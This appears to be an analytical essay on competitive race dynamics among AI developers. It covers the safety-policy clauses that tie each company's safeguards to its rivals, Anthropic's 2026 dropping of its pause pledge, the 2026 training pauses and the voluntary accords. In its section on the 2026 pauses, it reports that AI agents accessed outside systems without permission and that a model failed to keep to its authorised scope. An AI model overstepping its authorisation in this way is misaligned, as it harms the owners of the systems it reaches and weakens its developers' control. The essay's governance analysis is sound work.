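Anthropic did act alone on some safeguards. In May 2025 it activated its third level, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later judged that the burden on the company had been reasonable. It also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. A company isn't the best judge of its own influence, and governments were already proposing rules of this kind, but the order of events is consistent with Anthropic's claim. Developers can copy a rival's caution as well as its recklessness, as players did in the online race experiment.

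### How rivals entered the rules

The first change came in October 2024, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* highlights a footnote in the new version about a rival that reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the extra risk from its own models would then be small, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge how much risk AI posed overall, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic kept the footnote in its 2025 versions.

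OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause under the heading "Marginal risk". If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, because the rival has already raised the risk in the world and limited what OpenAI's precautions can achieve. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

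Google DeepMind is vaguer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, last revised in April 2026, says that some precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) had already presented its security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. Neither statement commits the company to anything if the rest of the field falls short.

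The table compares what each company told the public to expect if a close rival was careless.

| Policy | If a close rival skips its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | It might lower its safeguards and would say so |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It might lower its safeguards, but would keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 and 2026 | No stated rule |
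| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No promise to delay |

#### When the marginal risk is really small

The clauses are versions of the argument "if we don't, someone else will", and they are sound in the same circumstances as that argument. If anybody can already get detailed help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a terrorist whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's refusal protects few people.

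A model that escapes its developer's control is a different kind of danger, because each careless company adds its own chance of an escape. For this danger, OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from loosening its safety rules at all. But the clause covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of danger, so its effect depends heavily on how honestly OpenAI applies the condition.

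OpenAI would also be judging itself. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can accept or reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. One objection is that the least careful company ends up setting the standard. Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a rival releases a model with safeguards that score 40. If the clause's other conditions are met, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 41 and still be "more protective" than the rival. The requirement to announce the change is probably the better protection, because it gives customers and governments a chance to object.

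*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision, criticises the company's accountability because it relies on its own judgement with little outside checking. It is also hard to accuse a company of breaking a rule that it never clearly committed to.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version without the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

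Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had pulled ahead of it during a pause. The rewrite is therefore some of the most direct evidence that expectations about rivals affect how much risk a developer will accept.

Anthropic also had two reasons that would have applied even without competitors. First, it found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, some of the later safeguards looked impossible for any company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would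 probably take help from national security agencies.

#### What the new promises require

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds some conditional commitments:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
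- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay when a rival is close behind and not known to be careful, which is the situation most of the race models describe. It clarified in April, however, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026).

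The first commitment may seldom apply, because the developer with the top-scoring released model changes so often that it is hard to have clear evidence that no other developer is close. Even when the commitment applies, it limits the delay to roughly the length of the lead.

The second condition requires good evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of demonstrating strong precautions, the chance that all four do so is only 41%. The condition also can't get restraint started. If two careless companies both adopt this rule, neither has evidence that the other is careful, so neither breaks its promise by staying careless. If both are careful, the rule keeps them that way. Companies that adopt the rule therefore face a coordination problem,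 because it is compatible with either outcome.

Critics can reasonably say that a pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company most, and that Anthropic has now excused itself from pausing in that situation. The best reply is that by then nobody would have believed the old pledge. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes roughly this view. It prefers honesty about constraints to a commitment that the company wouldn't follow, and says the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. The change could therefore still do harm if rivals take it as a sign that Anthropic will never stop. The 2023 pledge gave them some reason to expect restraint from one competitor.

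#### Rules for AI that speeds up AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat self-accelerating research as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement includes a model that makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks could then appear faster than its staff could find and deal with them. At that level, it has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

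Anthropic's threshold helps define the "highly capable" models to which its promises of delay apply. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is therefore close to the point where these promises could begin to apply. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025 instead of 2018 to 2024, and measured only well-specified tasks.

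A company would most want to pause when its technology is speeding up its own development, but that is also when a few months' delay would put it furthest behind its rivals.

### Statements and pauses in 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said they would favour a pause if everyone joined. A month later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone. That decision is consistent with Amodei's statement, since both make restraint depend on what others do.

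The January statements don't show whether the companies face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer joint restraint to a race. They face a coordination problem if Hassabis and Amodei would each hold back even when sure that his rivals were holding back and that he could go ahead without consequences. In that case, reassurance might be enough. Otherwise, the companies need an agreement that somebody enforces.

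In July, employees addressed the subject in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had accessed outside systems without permission.

OpenAI described its response in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks in models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

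Another incident in September led OpenAI to widen its pause. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

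| Decision | How long | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Anthropic made narrower cuts; xAI released a new model on 12 August |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer | Several weeks | OpenAI also paused some training, then released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers from 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools, September | No end date | Anthropic released a model on 22 September; Google announced one on 30 September |
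| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No new date | As above |

#### Pausing while rivals continue

On a strong reading of the claim, rivals settle the matter, and no developer stops unless the others do. These events count against that. OpenAI's September decisions are the best evidence, because they were open-ended, covered its most capable models and came while its main competitors were announcing new ones. (The August pauses partly overlapped, but each company was reacting to its own incidents.)

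Rivals may still affect how long a developer pauses and how much it gives up. Most of the pauses were short or narrow. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause gives up about 8% of capability, which is probably too little to change anyone's position in the race. Anthropic also kept training new models during these months. But the pauses may have been short because the repairs didn't take long, so their length is weak evidence that the companies were watching their rivals.

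The kind of risk the companies were avoiding matters more. A company whose agent gets into someone else's computers faces lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. Much of this risk falls on the company itself, so it has reason to avoid it whatever its rivals do. The biologists who observed the pause in recombinant DNA research were in a similar position, because an accident would probably have harmed them first. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that companies will pause alone after their own embarrassing and visible failures. They are much weaker evidence that companies would do so over a shared risk that hasn't yet produced an incident.

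OpenAI's pause did not lead its rivals to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals respond to a visible stop by stopping too once the danger is high enough, but a firm that stops can't start again. OpenAI had said it intended to resume, so a rival that copied it could expect to lose ground as soon as OpenAI came back. Rivals might also have thought the problem was specific to OpenAI's systems.

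### Attempts to slow down together

On 12 September, between the two rounds of pauses, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, without waiting for others.

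That was a sensible place to start, because an evaluator inside a company is far less of a burden than a pause and could later tell rivals whether the company had really slowed down. The second step depends on that kind of information.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", without committing to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

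Altman's reply is a small example of restraint spreading from one company to another, though it concerned the easiest of the three steps. Zuckerberg's refusal is a bigger obstacle than it may look, because a promise that depends on every competitor fails when one of them declines. That matters a great deal unless he is right that each company can decide for itself when to delay, in which case no common pace is needed. He could also fairly say that Meta's delay was worth more than a rival's post.

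On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI. It could still help indirectly, since audits of several competitors might supply the "strong evidence" that Anthropic's policy calls for. But Chinese developers did not sign, so Anthropic would have to decide whether any of them is close enough to count under the policy.

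A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to China. Faster news about accidents might keep one government from being wrongly alarmed by the other. Schelling wanted to improve a rival's warning system for the same reason. But neither measure commits either government to restraint, and Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

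METR's later report, in November, on Anthropic's faster progress shows that a company's stated wish for joint restraint is a poor guide to its speed while it waits for the others. The report isn't evidence of a broken promise, because Anthropic never promised to slow down alone and most of the period covered was before the essay.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. People who believe a rival is about to win have a reason to cut corners on safety and avoid talking to the other side. Their rival can see this and draw the same conclusion about them.

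The two-developer example shows how words alone might do this. With a 40% danger and an 80–20 split, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be. Suppose both are 80% sure, and then a series of speeches about winning lowers that to 70%. Both now go fast, and each averages 18 instead of 50, even though the technology and the prize haven't changed.

With a 10% danger, the same speeches would make no difference, because going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. So the argument about rhetoric is strongest if AI developers have a coordination problem. Someone who thinks the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma will see talk of a race as accurate and expect polite language to achieve little.

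Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that when Americans began to speak of a race with China to build superintelligence, there was little evidence that China's government was pursuing it, and that such talk could start a real race. The American fear of a German bomb and the missile build-up that followed Khrushchev's boasts are partial precedents.

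I think talk of a race with China influences governments more than companies. Companies were competing for customers, staff and chips before anyone made a speech about China, and would continue if the speeches stopped. They also face real competition from Chinese developers, who have released models only months behind the best American ones. A company can see from its competitors' products and prices that it might lose business. A government has much less evidence about another government's secret intentions, so what people say about the race has more influence on what it believes.

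The same worry applies to the safety policies. When Anthropic writes that others would probably carry on during a pause, or OpenAI writes that it may lower its safeguards if a rival does, each also tells its rivals what to expect. Leaving out these clauses would hardly have reassured competitors, who could guess at them anyway. But a company that wants others to hold back could also say what it would do in return. Anthropic does this in its second commitment, for rivals that can prove they are careful.
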